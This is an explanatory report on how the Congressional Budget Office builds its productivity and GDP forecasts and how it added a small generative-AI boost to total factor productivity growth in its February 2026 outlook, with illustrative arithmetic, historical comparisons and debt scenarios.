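# How the Congressional Budget Office Estimates AI's Effect on Productivity and Economic Output

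## How CBO forecasts productivity and output

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) is a nonpartisan agency that provides the US Congress with budget and economic analysis. It prepares an economic forecast twice a year. According to *How CBO Produces Its 10-Year Economic Forecast* (Arnold, 2018), the agency uses these forecasts to project the federal budget and estimate what proposed laws would cost. For instance, it uses its projection of wages and salaries to forecast income tax receipts. In its February 2026 forecast, CBO (2026) expected productivity to grow somewhat faster as the use of generative AI (AI that produces text, code, images or other content) spreads.

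The forecast underlies CBO's baseline, which projects the budget and the economy for the current year and the next ten if current laws generally stay unchanged. Current law includes changes that Congress has already scheduled. In a July 2025 talk, CBO economist Aaron Betz gave the example of the deduction for state and local taxes, which was limited to $40,000 in 2025 but falls to a limit of $10,000 after 2029. The forecast incorporates the economic effects of that drop (Betz, 2025, *CBO's Economic Forecast*).

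CBO aims for the middle of the range of likely outcomes because Congress uses its budget projections to assess legislation. CBO's *Testimony on the Congressional Budget Office's Baseline Projections and Cost Estimates* calls the projections a "neutral benchmark" for that purpose. Projections that were too optimistic about growth would make future deficits look smaller than they are likely to be, and projections that were too pessimistic would make them look larger. The range of likely outcomes is wide. In *The Economic Outlook for 2026 to 2036 in 17 Slides* (2026), CBO estimated only about a two-thirds chance that real GDP growth in 2026 would fall between 0.5 and 3.9 percent.

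A forecast that aims for the middle of the possible outcomes can largely leave out a technology's small chance of a very large effect. Suppose a forecaster sees a 10 percent chance of an AI boom that adds 5 percentage points to annual growth, and otherwise expects no effect. The boom raises the average forecast by half a point but barely changes the median. If "the middle" means something close to the median, CBO could include only a modest AI effect in its baseline and still take the possibility of a boom seriously.

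### Potential GDP and actual GDP

CBO forecasts both potential and actual GDP. Potential GDP is the most output the economy can sustain, given its workers, capital and technology. Actual GDP moves above and below potential with the business cycle. For potential GDP, CBO uses a Solow-type growth model. Betz listed its main inputs as the potential labor force (the labor force at its maximum sustainable size), the flow of services from the capital stock, and potential total factor productivity in the nonfarm business sector (how productively the sector can combine labor and capital). For actual GDP, CBO uses a macroeconometric model, a large set of equations linking variables such as spending, prices, interest rates and employment.

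Potential GDP also keeps CBO's budget projections consistent with its economic ones. *Estimating and Projecting Potential Output Using CBO's Forecasting Growth Model* (Shackleton 2018) describes it as a key input to both that helps CBO match its projections of labor and capital with its projections of the taxes that workers and owners of capital will pay. But nobody can observe potential GDP, so CBO's figures for it are estimates even for years long past. *Comparing Measures of Potential Output* (Guisinger, Owyang and Shell 2018) points out that economists have no true value against which to check such estimates.

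CBO's output forecast depends mainly on the business cycle in the early years and on potential GDP in the later ones. CBO explained in 2015 that it estimates both the potential and the cyclical parts of output for roughly the first half of its ten-year projection. After that, it stops forecasting the cycle and assumes that actual GDP grows at the same rate as potential GDP but stays slightly below it.

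CBO's analysis of the 2025 reconciliation act, a large tax and spending law, shows how the agency shifts from a demand model to a growth model over time. CBO (2026) gives a central estimate that an extra dollar of demand adds $1.15 to output over four quarters. The total falls to $0.50 over eight quarters, partly because the Federal Reserve acts to offset the stimulus, and there is no further effect after that. The agency relied entirely on its short-term demand model for 2025 and 2026. It then cut that model's weight to 75 percent in 2027, 50 percent in 2028 and 25 percent in 2029, and gave the rest to a growth model. AI can raise GDP quickly through spending on data centers, but a lasting gain in productivity has to come through potential GDP.

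In its February 2026 forecast, CBO projected that potential GDP would grow by an average of 2.1 percent a year from 2026 to 2030 and 1.8 percent a year from 2031 to 2036. CBO attributed the slowdown to slower growth in potential output per member of the labor force, a measure of productivity.

### The growth formula

The agency keeps two versions of its growth model. The forecasting version singles out the nonfarm business sector, the part of the economy for which economists most often quote productivity figures. The policy growth model, which CBO uses to analyze laws, treats the whole economy as one sector and yields a projection consistent with the one behind the forecast. It is simpler, and it is the version whose formula CBO set out in its paper on the reconciliation act:

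Y = A × K^0.4 × H^0.6

Here Y is real potential GDP (real meaning adjusted for changes in prices), A is an index of potential total factor productivity, K is the flow of services from capital, including owner-occupied housing, and H is an index of potential hours worked. Economists call this a Cobb-Douglas production function. The exponent 0.4 is capital's average share of national income in the historical data, which leaves 0.6 for labor. Because the two exponents sum to one, doubling both capital and hours doubles output. Taking logarithms and comparing one year with the next turns the product into a sum:

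growth of potential GDP ≈ growth of potential TFP + 0.4 × growth of capital services + 0.6 × growth of potential hours

Capital services are what the capital stock contributes to production in a year, as distinct from its market value. A server loses its usefulness within a few years and an office building over decades, so a dollar's worth of servers has to deliver more service per year than a dollar's worth of office building to be worth buying. Potential hours are the hours people would work if the economy were running at its maximum sustainable rate.

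Total factor productivity (TFP) is the part of output that measured labor and capital do not explain. Economists cannot measure it directly, so they subtract the weighted growth of capital and hours worked from the growth of output and call the remainder TFP growth. CBO (2019) cautioned that TFP is "actually a measure of unexplained growth", though people often treat it as a measure of technological progress. It includes the effects of new inventions, better management, workers moving to more productive industries, and measurement errors.

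Some round numbers, purely illustrative, show how the formula works. Suppose potential TFP grows by 1.0 percent a year, capital services by 2.5 percent and potential hours by 0.5 percent. Then:

1.0 + (0.4 × 2.5) + (0.6 × 0.5) = 1.0 + 1.0 + 0.3 = 2.3 percent

Labor productivity, by contrast, is real output per hour worked, as in the Congressional Research Service's *Productivity Growth* (2025). In the example, it grows by 2.3 − 0.5 = 1.8 percent. TFP contributes 1.0 percentage point of that, and capital deepening, or capital growing faster than hours, contributes the other 0.8 (0.4 × 2.0). *The Daily Dish*, a newsletter from the policy group American Action Forum, illustrates the difference between capital deepening and TFP growth by comparing a better tool for a worker, such as a backhoe or a computer, with a better way of doing business that makes everything more productive.

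AI can affect both capital services and total factor productivity (TFP). When a firm buys servers or software, the purchase counts as investment and adds to capital services. TFP includes only the output beyond what the formula credits to the extra capital. A boom in AI spending could therefore raise labor productivity noticeably while barely changing TFP, so a forecast of "AI's effect on productivity" is ambiguous unless it specifies the measure.

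Faster TFP growth also increases the capital stock over time. Higher output per worker makes additional equipment worth buying, and higher incomes supply the saving to pay for it. CBO's framework includes both channels. In the textbook Solow model, where capital eventually grows as fast as output, each additional 0.3 point of TFP growth adds 0.3 point to output growth at first and 0.5 point in the long run (0.3 divided by labor's share of 0.6). A ten-year forecast would capture only part of this long-run effect.

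Faster productivity growth increases taxable income, but it also raises interest rates. In analyzing the reconciliation act, CBO assumed that each additional percentage point of potential TFP growth, averaged over several years, raises the natural rate of interest by 2.45 percentage points. The natural rate is the short-term real return that balances saving and borrowing after the effects of the business cycle have faded. Under that assumption, a lasting increase of 0.1 percentage points in TFP growth would raise the natural rate by about a quarter of a point. Because federal debt is already 101 percent of GDP in 2026, higher interest costs would offset some of the added revenue.

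### Where the TFP number comes from

CBO can project hours from the size and age of the population, and capital from expected investment. It has much less to work with for total factor productivity (TFP), which is a residual. The economist Mason observed in *CBO Forecasts* that almost everything in the growth model except the potential labor force is extrapolated from trend. In the early 2000s, CBO fitted a segmented line to past TFP to estimate its trend. By July 2025, according to Betz, CBO based its forecast of long-run TFP growth on a 25-year weighted average of past growth.

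CBO starts with this average. When a policy or an economic change departs significantly from the experience of those 25 years, CBO estimates its effect separately and adds it, or in Betz's phrase, the effect is "layered on top". Betz gave no weights for the individual years, so outsiders cannot reproduce the average exactly. American Action Forum put the resulting rate of TFP growth in CBO's 2026 forecast at 1.1 percent.

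Immigration shows how the layering works. Net immigration to the United States surged in the early 2020s, well beyond what the historical average could reflect. CBO constructed a counterfactual in which it stayed near its pre-2020 level and asked how the additional workers would change TFP. It found two effects that pull in opposite directions:

- The new workers were on average younger and less educated than the rest of the labor force and tended to take jobs in less productive industries. That holds TFP down over the following five years.
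- Some of them worked in science, technology, engineering and mathematics, where they add to innovation. That effect raises TFP, slowly, over ten years.

CBO adjusted the TFP forecast for both effects. The additional hours of work entered the formula separately, through H. For the immigration enforcement in the 2025 reconciliation act, CBO applied the same reasoning in reverse. It reasoned that removing less educated workers raises average productivity while losing scientists and engineers lowers it, and it judged the net effect on TFP to be positive.

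Research and development is a closer analogue to AI. CBO concludes from the literature that private research benefits the economy by more than the investing firm can capture, because others learn from it. When a tax break encourages research, the agency therefore adds the wider benefit to potential TFP. For public infrastructure, CBO estimates that an additional dollar of capital raises potential GDP by 12.4 cents, before depreciation. CBO needs a body of studies to estimate the size of each effect, and the literature on generative AI is only a few years old.

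When Betz described the method, he said CBO was still working on how to fit its separate estimates, such as those for recent policies, more consistently into its baseline TFP projection. The agenda for the October 31, 2025, meeting of CBO's panel of economic advisers (CBO 2025) lists a presentation by Betz and his colleague Molly Shatto on forecasting TFP growth, with the productivity economist Jonathan Haskel as discussant. CBO may have changed details of the method before its February 2026 forecast.

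### What the average implies for a new technology

Betz's presentation did not mention AI, so this paragraph is an inference from the method. A 25-year window ending in 2024 covers the spread of broadband, smartphones, cloud computing and online retail, along with any effect they had on TFP. By projecting the average forward, CBO in effect assumes that innovation will raise TFP at about the same rate over the next decade. If AI's effect is similar to that of those earlier technologies, the forecast already includes its gains, and adding them separately would count them twice. CBO would raise its projection because of AI only if it expected AI to do more for TFP than past innovation did. An economist using this method could think AI very important and still leave the projection unchanged, for example because other sources of growth are weakening.

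The average also responds slowly to changes in growth. If, for illustration, every year had equal weight and AI lifted TFP growth half a point above the average for two years, the 25-year average would rise by 0.04 point. Heavier weights on recent years would speed this up, but unless they were very heavy, a real acceleration would take many years to show up in the trend without an explicit adjustment. To reflect AI sooner, CBO has to make that adjustment, which means judging the size of the effect before the data can establish it.

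CBO faced a similar question earlier about computers. *CBO's Revised Method for Estimating and Projecting Potential TFP*, a January 2005 background paper by Arnold, reports that TFP growth averaged 0.8 percent a year from 1973 to 1994 and 1.3 percent from 1994 to 1999. Some analysts argued that the acceleration was permanent because firms everywhere could use computers to cut costs. CBO assumed that much of it was temporary and focused more on the production of computers than on their use. Starting in January 2000, it modeled the computer sector separately. It removed the effect of improving computer quality from the TFP data, estimated the trend in what remained, and then added the computer effect back. The computer effect accounted for about 0.2 percentage point of the acceleration.

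Five years later CBO dropped the adjustment. Revisions to the historical data had cut the late-1990s acceleration roughly in half, which is a reason not to read much into a few good years of productivity figures. Strong growth from 2001 to 2004 had also raised the ordinary trend enough that the surge no longer stood out. The change in method raised projected TFP growth by about 0.1 percentage points, to an average of 1.3 percent a year over the following decade.

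## December 2024: adoption, past technologies and reasons for caution

The Congressional Budget Office's first report on AI, *Artificial Intelligence and Its Potential Effects on the Economy* (2024), came out on December 20. CBO wrote it at the request of the House Budget Committee, which had held a roundtable on AI and the economy earlier that year with Andrew McAfee, a research scientist at the MIT Sloan School of Management, and Jason Payne, the chief technology officer of Microsoft Federal. CBO described how AI adoption could affect the economy and the federal budget, but called the direction, size and timing of the budget effects uncertain. The House Budget Committee (2024) described the analysis as "top-line" and "qualitative".

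Even the direction of AI's effect on the federal budget is uncertain because AI can raise or lower both revenues and spending. Faster growth raises tax receipts. But according to Werner's (2024) summary of the analysis, *AI Adoption May Reshape U.S. Economy and Federal Budget, CBO Report Finds*, businesses that invest heavily in AI may have less taxable income at first, and workers who lose their jobs may turn to federal support programs. In passages that the House Budget Committee quoted, CBO also suggested that the government's own use of AI could help the Internal Revenue Service audit taxpayers and could reduce improper payments in Medicare, Medicaid and Social Security. It added that if AI improved government services, federal programs might spend more to take advantage of it.

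Some of these budget effects would barely change GDP. Stopping a fraudulent Medicare claim saves the government money without producing anything. The national accounts also value most government services at what they cost to provide, so an agency that does better work with the same staff adds little to measured output. AI's effects on the deficit and on productivity are therefore separate estimates, and the productivity estimate depends mainly on private businesses.

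CBO does estimate some changes in productivity. For example, Betz reported CBO's estimate that an extra $500 billion of federal infrastructure spending would raise real GDP in 2034 by 0.12 percent if funded by cutting other spending, and by 0.05 percent if funded by borrowing. CBO based that estimate on published studies of the US economy. In 2024 the research on generative AI consisted largely of studies of particular tasks and firms, which provide a limited basis for forecasting the whole economy.

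### How many businesses used AI

About 5 percent of US businesses were using AI in significant ways, according to Werner's summary, which is close to the figure from the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey. Fortune (2024) reported that the share of firms using AI to produce goods and services rose from 3.7 percent in the fall of 2023 to 5.4 percent in February 2024. Firms expected the share to reach 6.6 percent by early fall. Use was highest among information technology firms, and many businesses had not yet seen a need for AI. Common uses were marketing automation, virtual agents and the analysis of data and text.

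A count of firms is a rough guide to how much of the economy AI reaches. A two-person shop and a national bank each count once, so the 5 percent figure understates the share of workers whose employer uses AI. But a firm also counts as a user even if only one department has tried the technology, which makes AI's reach look larger than it is.

The U.S. Census Bureau's *Is AI Use Increasing Among Small Businesses?* (2024) cites data for 2017 and 2018 showing that AI use rose with firm size, as it does for other advanced technologies. The bureau thought generative AI might change this pattern. That seems plausible, since a small firm can subscribe to a chatbot without hiring data scientists. If small firms catch up, adoption could spread faster than the record of earlier, more expensive kinds of AI suggests.

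*The Macroeconomic Effects of Artificial Intelligence* (Weinstock and Tierno 2024), a Congressional Research Service brief from September 2024, explained that AI's economic effects depend largely on how much businesses use it. The brief judged that workplace use could take over a decade to reach roughly 40 percent or more, so the effects might be small for now and grow later. Whether that estimate was too slow depends on whether one counts individuals or firms. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen 2026) reports that by late 2025, about 41 percent of individuals in one survey reported using generative AI for work, but only about 18 percent of firms had adopted AI.

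### From adoption to output

Businesses can gain from AI by producing the same output with less labor or capital, or by offering something new. Either can raise total factor productivity (TFP). CBO reasons similarly about other technologies. Betz gave the example of government auctions of radio spectrum, which CBO expected to raise TFP by improving wireless services and lowering their price. Gains from new products are harder to measure than cost savings. For example, much of the value people get from a free chatbot doesn't appear in GDP.

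The cost-saving route is easier to work through. The three main quantities are the share of working hours in jobs that use AI, the share of tasks in those jobs that AI helps with, and the share of time it saves on those tasks. Their product is the share of all working time that AI saves. If people put that time to use, the effect is like adding hours of labor. Labor has an exponent of 0.6 in CBO's growth formula, so the first-round gain in TFP is about 0.6 times the share of time saved.

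The figures below are invented to show how the calculation works, and are not CBO's. They assume that AI use starts near zero and takes ten years to reach the level shown.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Hours in jobs that use AI | 30% | 50% | 80% |
| Tasks AI helps with in those jobs | 10% | 20% | 40% |
| Time saved on those tasks | 10% | 15% | 30% |
| Working time saved overall | 0.3% | 1.5% | 9.6% |
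| Approximate total gain in TFP | 0.2% | 0.9% | 6% |
| Added to annual TFP growth | 0.02 points | 0.09 points | 0.6 points |

No single input differs by more than a factor of four between the low and high cases, but the result differs by a factor of about thirty. An agency therefore has good reason to describe the channels first and wait before giving a number. Impressive results on individual tasks also need not imply a large effect on the economy. In the middle case, AI saves 15 percent of the time on the tasks it helps with, yet TFP rises by less than 1 percent over the decade.

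The calculation also assumes that the workers in the original studies resemble other workers, which may not be true. In a passage quoted by the House Budget Committee, CBO wrote that generative AI can complement low-skilled workers within an occupation, at least to some degree, whereas research on earlier forms of AI had found that it boosted the wages of some skilled workers. Werner gives the example of customer service, where generative AI has helped less experienced workers resolve issues faster. If less experienced workers gain the most, a study that includes many of them will overstate the gain for experienced workers.

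AI's effect on output also depends on employment. AI can raise a firm's productivity by letting it do the same work with fewer people. But the economy produces more only if the firm keeps its workers and expands, or if those it lets go find other work. If they stay unemployed, the country gets roughly the same output from fewer hours, so labor productivity can rise sharply while GDP hardly changes.

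### Steam, electricity and the internet

In another passage that the House Budget Committee quoted, CBO wrote that AI "could transform society" as the steam engine and electrification did. According to Werner, CBO also identified AI as an emerging general-purpose technology and compared it with the internet. These comparisons concern how broad AI's effects might be and do not include a growth rate or a date.

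In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026), Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues describe three characteristics of a general-purpose technology: it spreads widely, it leads to many related innovations, and its core technology keeps improving. Such technologies contribute significantly to productivity growth for many years. Carollo and colleagues think AI appears to meet all three conditions. They also report that most firms were using it lightly or not at all.

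Electrification is the more useful of CBO's two historical examples because it shows what causes the delay. Early factories often replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts that carried power to each machine. This saved some fuel, but the larger gains came when manufacturers gave each machine its own motor, because they could then arrange the machines in the order the work required. That meant redesigning factories, and often building new ones. A business that adds a chatbot to its existing procedures may likewise see only small gains until it reorganizes its work.

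The choice of comparison matters for CBO's forecast. The 25-year average behind its TFP projection covers the spread of the internet but not electrification. The projection would therefore need little or no adjustment if AI's effect were on the scale of the internet's, but a substantial increase if it were on the scale of electrification's. A reader who accepts both comparisons could defend either forecast.

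### Level effects and growth effects

Economists also sort inventions by how long they raise productivity growth. The standard examples are the light bulb, the dynamo (an electric generator) and the microscope. This classification isn't CBO's, but it helps show which questions CBO's comparisons leave unanswered.

The light bulb, a labor-saving invention, raised productivity growth while people were adopting it. Once nearly everyone had it, the boost to growth ended, but output per hour stayed permanently higher (a level effect). The dynamo did more because it led to new products and new ways of organizing work, and because it kept improving, which gave businesses more changes to adopt. The microscope helped people make discoveries. Inventions like it lower the cost of research, so they can speed up progress in many fields at once.

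Some simple algebra makes the difference between the first two clearer. Let s be the share of the economy that has adopted a technology and g the productivity gain the technology would bring if everyone used it. The gain so far is g × s, and in a given year it grows by approximately:

g × (change in s) + s × (change in g)

For a light bulb, g stays fixed and only the first term matters. If g is 5 percent and adoption rises from 10 to 20 percent in a year, productivity growth is half a percentage point higher that year. If adoption rises from 90 to 92 percent, growth is 0.1 percentage point higher, even though far more people now use the technology. The boost to growth depends on how fast adoption is rising, which is easy to forget when reading survey figures.

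For a dynamo, g rises as well. Suppose 90 percent of the economy uses the technology and improvements raise g from 5 to 5.5 percent. That adds 0.45 percentage points to growth in that year, even with no new adopters. Such gains can continue as long as the technology keeps improving and businesses keep finding ways to use it.

In the microscope case, AI raises the growth rate of TFP. If all TFP growth came from research, and AI made research 10 percent more productive, TFP growth would rise from 1.1 percent a year to about 1.2 percent. Attributing all TFP growth to research is generous, since TFP reflects much else. The increase could also fade if discoveries become harder to make once researchers have found the easier ones. Discoveries also take time to reach production, as CBO assumed in its immigration estimates.

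Some evidence suggests that generative AI resembles both the dynamo and the microscope. If it does, steam and electricity are suitable historical comparisons for CBO to use, because the effects of both went well beyond a single round of adoption. But such effects are hard to distinguish in a ten-year forecast from a one-time increase in the level of productivity, which can also raise growth throughout the decade if businesses are still adopting the technology. The difference becomes clearer later, when adoption levels off, so it matters more for CBO's 30-year budget projections than for its baseline.

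### Why the gains may be small or slow

Low adoption is the most straightforward reason for caution. The National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2025) found that AI had substantially raised productivity in certain tasks but had barely affected overall productivity so far, as expected when few businesses used it. But the National Academies thought the effect could be quite large within this decade, because AI applies to so many tasks and adoption was growing rapidly.

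Werner's summary of the CBO analysis also lists high training costs, energy requirements and a scarcity of data among other hurdles. Expensive energy raises the price of using AI and can delay new data centers, but companies can eventually build more power plants. A lasting shortage of data would be more serious because it could slow the improvement of the models and leave AI closer to the light bulb than to the dynamo. That had not happened by mid-2026. Carollo and colleagues describe rapid progress in AI capabilities and sharply rising investment in data centers, although the boom in construction had pushed up the price of memory chips.

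Businesses also have to change how they work. RAND, a research organization, notes that productivity gains typically lag behind technological breakthroughs, and that AI may require organizational redesign, further scientific advances and other substantial investments before it raises productivity. These investments can depress measured productivity at first. When employees spend a month reorganizing a department around AI, productivity statistics include their hours but largely miss the value of the better procedures until those procedures increase output.

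MIT's *CBO Report* (2024) notes that CBO cited research by Daron Acemoglu and David Autor. Acemoglu's own estimate of AI's effect on productivity is among the lower ones. He mostly doubts that the gains will be large, whereas the history of electrification mostly suggests that they may be slow to arrive. Late gains would fall outside the ten-year budget window but still help pay for the debt in later decades, while small gains would never help much.

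## February 2026: a small AI gain enters the forecast

CBO began to count AI's effects in two publications a month apart. The first, in January 2026, was a short update to its economic forecast through 2028. CBO (2026) projected that real GDP would grow by 2.2 percent in 2026 and by 1.8 percent in each of the next two years. It listed the adoption of generative AI among the things supporting growth in 2027 and 2028, along with the extra labor supply and investment it expected from the 2025 reconciliation act, but it did not estimate AI's contribution separately.

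The second was *The Budget and Economic Outlook: 2026 to 2036*, published on February 11. Its summary cites "faster productivity growth as generative artificial intelligence (AI) is more widely adopted" and contrasts this with the slow growth of an aging labor force. The full report gives the numbers. *How Will AI Impact the Federal Budget?* (Gaudette and Moller 2026), a memo from the think tank Third Way, reports that CBO expects greater investment in AI and greater use of it to raise TFP growth by 0.1 percentage point a year over the decade. The forecast puts output in 2036 1 percent higher than it would be without AI, according to *Trump's immigration curbs will help take 2.4 million people out of the workforce* (Bove 2026).

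Other accounts give the same 0.1 percentage point but apply it to different measures. The American Enterprise Institute (AEI) calls it a boost to productivity, while the Reuters reporters Lawder and Cowan call it a boost to GDP of about 10 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) a year. The difference hardly matters for an effect this small, as the arithmetic below shows, but it would matter for a larger one.

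*America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, dates CBO's first productivity adjustment to February 2026. That can be true only of adjustments for AI, since CBO had earlier adjusted TFP for computers and for immigration. The AI gain slightly predates the February report, because CBO closed the economic forecast behind its January and February publications on December 3, 2025. When CBO explained in January what had changed since its September 2025 forecast, it listed the government shutdown, tariffs and immigration, but not AI. Either AI's effect through 2028 was too small to list, or CBO had already allowed for it in the September forecast.

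### CBO's reasoning

CBO's brief explanation of the gain appears in Quartz's *Trump's tariffs amount to self-inflicted blows that will drag down the economy*. CBO expects the spread of "generative AI applications currently in production" to make businesses more efficient and better organized, but only gradually, because they typically take years to build such technologies into their work.

Read literally, "currently in production" means that CBO counted the spread of tools that businesses could already buy in late 2025, but not the effect of better models still to come. The spread of existing tools would have a level effect, like the light bulb's. AI has improved a great deal since December 2025, and an estimate made on this basis would leave out the effect of those improvements. But CBO may have used the phrase loosely, and a single sentence is weak evidence of what its economists included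 in the estimate.

CBO also described how the estimate could be wrong. Quartz reports that CBO thinks AI could speed up the development of new products and new tasks for workers, or merely keep innovation at the pace of the last two decades. In the second case, the right adjustment would be about zero, because CBO's 25-year average already includes that pace.

The outlook's summary, the accompanying slides and the CBO director's later Senate testimony don't explain how CBO arrived at the 0.1 point. They give no path for adoption, no estimate of the time AI saves and no list of studies behind the figure. From these documents, an outsider can't tell whether CBO expects few businesses to use AI or expects many to use it and gain little. This makes the estimate harder to test, because a survey that found rapid adoption would be strong evidence against the first view but very little evidence against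 the second.

On March 11, 2026, CBO's director, Phillip Swagel, testified before the Senate Finance Committee's subcommittee on fiscal responsibility and economic growth. His testimony, *The Budget and Economic Outlook* (Swagel 2026), repeated the report's executive summary, including its sentence on generative AI. Senators Chuck Grassley and Elizabeth Warren then sent written questions about federal spending, Medicare's hospital trust fund, household saving, tariffs, missile defense and the Pentagon's use of contractors. CBO's *Answers to Questions for the Record* (2026), dated May 6, do not mention AI.

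### What 0.1 percentage point adds up to

An extra 0.1 percentage point of growth each year for ten years compounds to

1.001^10 ≈ 1.010

or 1.0 percent. Counting both 2026 and 2036 makes eleven years and 1.1 percent. Either way the result agrees with the 1 percent that Bove reports. Rounding leaves a good deal of room, though. A figure that rounds to 0.1 could be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.15, which over ten years means a gain of between 0.5 and 1.5 percent.

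Swagel gave projected federal debt in 2036 as $56.2 trillion, or 120 percent of GDP, which implies a GDP of about $46.7 trillion. The 1 percent gain would therefore be worth roughly $460 billion that year. If the government collects 17.8 percent of it in revenue, the share CBO projects for the whole economy, the gain would bring in about $80 billion, compared with a projected deficit of $3.1 trillion.

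CBO expects AI's effects to be gradual, so the yearly gain may start below 0.1 percentage point and end above it. Suppose, for illustration, that it rises evenly from zero to 0.2 point over the decade. Output in 2036 is still about 1 percent higher, but halfway through the decade it is only about 0.25 percent higher, compared with 0.5 percent under a constant gain. The Treasury would then collect most of the extra revenue late in the decade.

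So far this treats a gain in TFP as an equal gain in GDP. Two things can drive them apart:

- CBO's forecasting model applies TFP to the nonfarm business sector, which produces roughly three-quarters of GDP. Government, farms, nonprofit institutions and the services of owner-occupied housing make up most of the rest. If AI adds 0.1 point to TFP growth in that sector and nothing elsewhere, it adds only about 0.075 point to GDP growth at first.
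- Capital responds. In the textbook Solow model, the long-run effect is the initial one divided by 0.6, which turns 0.075 into 0.125. Ten years is too short for the whole of that.

Over a decade, these figures give a GDP gain of about 0.8 to 1.3 percent, a range that includes 1 percent. An older CBO scenario also suggests that the two adjustments roughly cancel. According to American Action Forum, CBO estimated in 2024 that if TFP grew 0.5 percentage points a year more slowly than in its long-term baseline, output in 2054 would be about 14 percent lower. Compounding a 0.5-point annual shortfall over thirty years also gives about 14 percent.

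The boom in data centers raises output in CBO's forecast mostly through demand and capital services, so the 0.1 point does not measure how much the boom contributes to GDP. CBO projects that real business fixed investment, meaning purchases of equipment, structures and intellectual property such as software, will grow by 3.9 percent in 2026. Swagel attributed that growth to investment in generative AI and to the tax incentives in the reconciliation act. Bove reports that by February, large technology firms had committed around $650 billion to AI infrastructure for the year.

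### Why overall growth stays at 1.8 percent

CBO projects that real GDP will grow by an average of 1.8 percent a year from 2027 to 2036. It says growth after 2026 is generally the same as it projected in January 2025, before it listed AI among the reasons for its forecast. AI therefore helped offset other factors that reduced projected growth, but did not raise the overall rate.

The potential GDP figures in Swagel's testimony show the opposing forces. All are average annual growth rates, in percent, and "productivity" means potential output per member of the labor force.

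| Period | Potential labor force | Productivity | Real potential GDP |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1991–2001 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 3.4 |
| 2002–2007 | 0.9 | 1.4 | 2.4 |
| 2008–2025 | 0.7 | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| 2026–2030 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 2.1 |
| 2031–2036 | 0.4 | 1.4 | 1.8 |

Slow labor force growth is the main reason potential GDP grows much less than it did in the 1990s. The labor force grows at the same rate in both halves of the coming decade, so its growth doesn't explain the slowdown within that period.

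CBO projects that productivity will grow 0.3 percentage points a year faster from 2026 to 2030 than it did from 2008 to 2025. AI accounts for about a third of that difference, or 0.1 point a year. From 2031 to 2036 the difference shrinks to 0.1 point, so without AI, productivity would grow at about the same rate as it did from 2008 to 2025. These comparisons are rough because the figures are rounded.

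Lower immigration is the largest new drag on the labor force. CBO now expects 2.4 million fewer working-age Americans in 2035 than it did a year earlier, Bove reports. If all of them would have worked, the US labor force of roughly 170 million would be about 1.4 percent smaller. CBO's growth formula gives labor an exponent of 0.6, so output would be about 0.8 percent lower. Some of them would not have worked, so the initial loss is probably nearer 0.5 percent. The loss grows as businesses buy less equipment for a smaller workforce. By this rough estimate, which is not CBO's, the change in population alone offsets half or more of the gain from AI.

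CBO expects tariffs to directly lower productivity in the near term, when AI's contribution is likely to be smallest. Quartz quotes CBO's explanation that tariffs shift resources toward less productive activities, such as making goods the country used to import. The reconciliation act's boost to demand also fades after 2026, and Lawder and Cowan list larger federal deficits as a further drag.

According to AEI, the Trump administration expected growth of 3.0 percent a year, compared with CBO's 1.8 percent. The 1.2-point difference is twelve times the growth CBO attributes to AI.

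The administration and CBO also differed over interest rates. The administration argued for lower rates on the basis of productivity gains from AI, and Kevin Warsh, then the nominee to chair the Federal Reserve, had made the same argument, according to Lawder and Cowan. The usual reasoning is that when businesses can produce more at lower cost, prices rise more slowly and the Federal Reserve has less need to restrain spending. CBO expects faster productivity growth to push rates up, because it makes investment more attractive and raises the demand for funds. In its February slides, CBO cited faster productivity growth and higher federal debt as reasons rates would stay above their averages of the past decade.

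### How far off the forecast could be

CBO publishes several ranges around its forecast, but none is specific to AI. Readers can learn little about AI from the range for real GDP growth in 2026, 0.5 to 3.9 percent, because one year's growth depends mostly on the business cycle.

CBO estimates about a two-thirds chance that nominal GDP, which includes inflation, will grow by an average of between 2.7 and 5.1 percent a year from the end of 2024 to the end of 2036. Over those twelve years, the low end would raise nominal GDP by about 38 percent and the high end by about 82 percent. A 1 percent gain from AI is small compared with that range. CBO listed AI's contribution to growth among the key uncertainties in its forecast, Bove notes, but its ranges combine that uncertainty with everything else that could go differently, from recessions to inflation. Douglas Elmendorf, who directed the agency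 from 2009 to 2015, told The Center Square that he would put in a bigger boost from AI, though he doubts that anybody can know the right number.

CBO has also estimated how a lasting change in TFP growth would affect federal debt. CBO's May 2025 report *The Long-Term Budget Outlook Under Alternative Scenarios* projects that debt will rise from 100 percent of GDP in 2025 to 156 percent in 2055 if current laws stay in place. The report also presents eight alternative scenarios, six for the economy and two for the budget. In the scenario where productivity grows 0.5 percentage point a year faster, debt reaches only about 113 percent of GDP, according to The Irish Times' *Could AI help America out of its debt hole?* (2025).

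The newspaper presented this as a scenario for AI, though it acknowledged that CBO did not attribute the faster growth to AI alone. CBO's scenario shows the effects of faster TFP growth from any cause and does not estimate how likely that growth is. The assumed increase is also five times the AI gain that CBO later put in its baseline, and it lasts for thirty years. If the effect on debt shrinks in proportion, an increase of 0.1 point sustained for that long would lower debt in 2055 by about 9 percent of GDP, leaving it far above today's level.

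Slower growth does comparable damage. In CBO's 2024 edition of the scenarios, TFP growth 0.5 point below the baseline raises debt to 211 percent of GDP by the end of 2054, according to the American Action Forum. That edition has its own baseline, so the 211 percent is not directly comparable with the 156 percent above. Income per person in 2054 is $17,400 lower with slower growth and $20,800 higher with faster growth. Interest rates are half a point lower in the slow-growth case, which limits the government's interest costs somewhat. The fall in rates is smaller than CBO's rule for the natural rate of interest implies, probably in part because the much larger debt pushes rates back up.

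CBO publishes rules of thumb that estimate how much deficits over the ten-year budget window would change if one economic variable differed from the forecast. CBO's *How Changes in Economic Conditions Might Affect the Federal Budget*, published in April 2026, presents four unfavorable scenarios. Each would add between $166 billion and $379 billion to the $24.4 trillion in baseline deficits from 2027 to 2036. The 2024 edition includes slower productivity growth as one of the four. The workbook that accompanied the 2025 edition lets users vary productivity growth, labor force growth, interest rates and inflation. Productivity growth is thus a single variable in these exercises, with no separate setting for AI.

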